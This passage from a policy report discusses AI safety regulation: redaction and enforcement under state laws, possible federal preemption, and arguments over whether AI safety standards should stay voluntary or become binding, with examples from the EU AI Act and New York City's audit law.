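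The public may also see only part of the results, because developers can redact the reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Members of the public cannot sue under the law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

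The future of all three laws is uncertain. The White House has urged Congress to override state laws on AI, and KPMG says it is unclear whether the federal government will challenge the three laws. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license independent verification organisations to audit the largest developers.

### Whether standards should stay voluntary

Supporters of voluntary standards argue that a committee can revise a standard far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. If a law requires today's test methods, auditors may have to keep using them even after it is clear that they no longer work.

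Some people who want flexibility still want binding law. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency suits a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Developers would have to disclose and keep their safety commitments, but could choose what to commit to.

Critics reply that companies ignore voluntary standards when following them is inconvenient. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations itself, such as those about how much computing power a developer used. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines.

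There is evidence for both complaints. Developers of frontier models still choose how much access to give outside evaluators, which supports the critics. But New York City made a poor audit standard compulsory, and most of the employers that researchers checked still published no audit.

The EU's approach to high-risk systems avoids part of this conflict by requiring developers to meet the duty but not to follow the standard. A developer with a better method than the standard's can use it without waiting for the next edition. But someone has to judge whether the method is better, and under internal control the developer does this first. Public authorities that review the method later will need enough technical staff to challenge that judgment.
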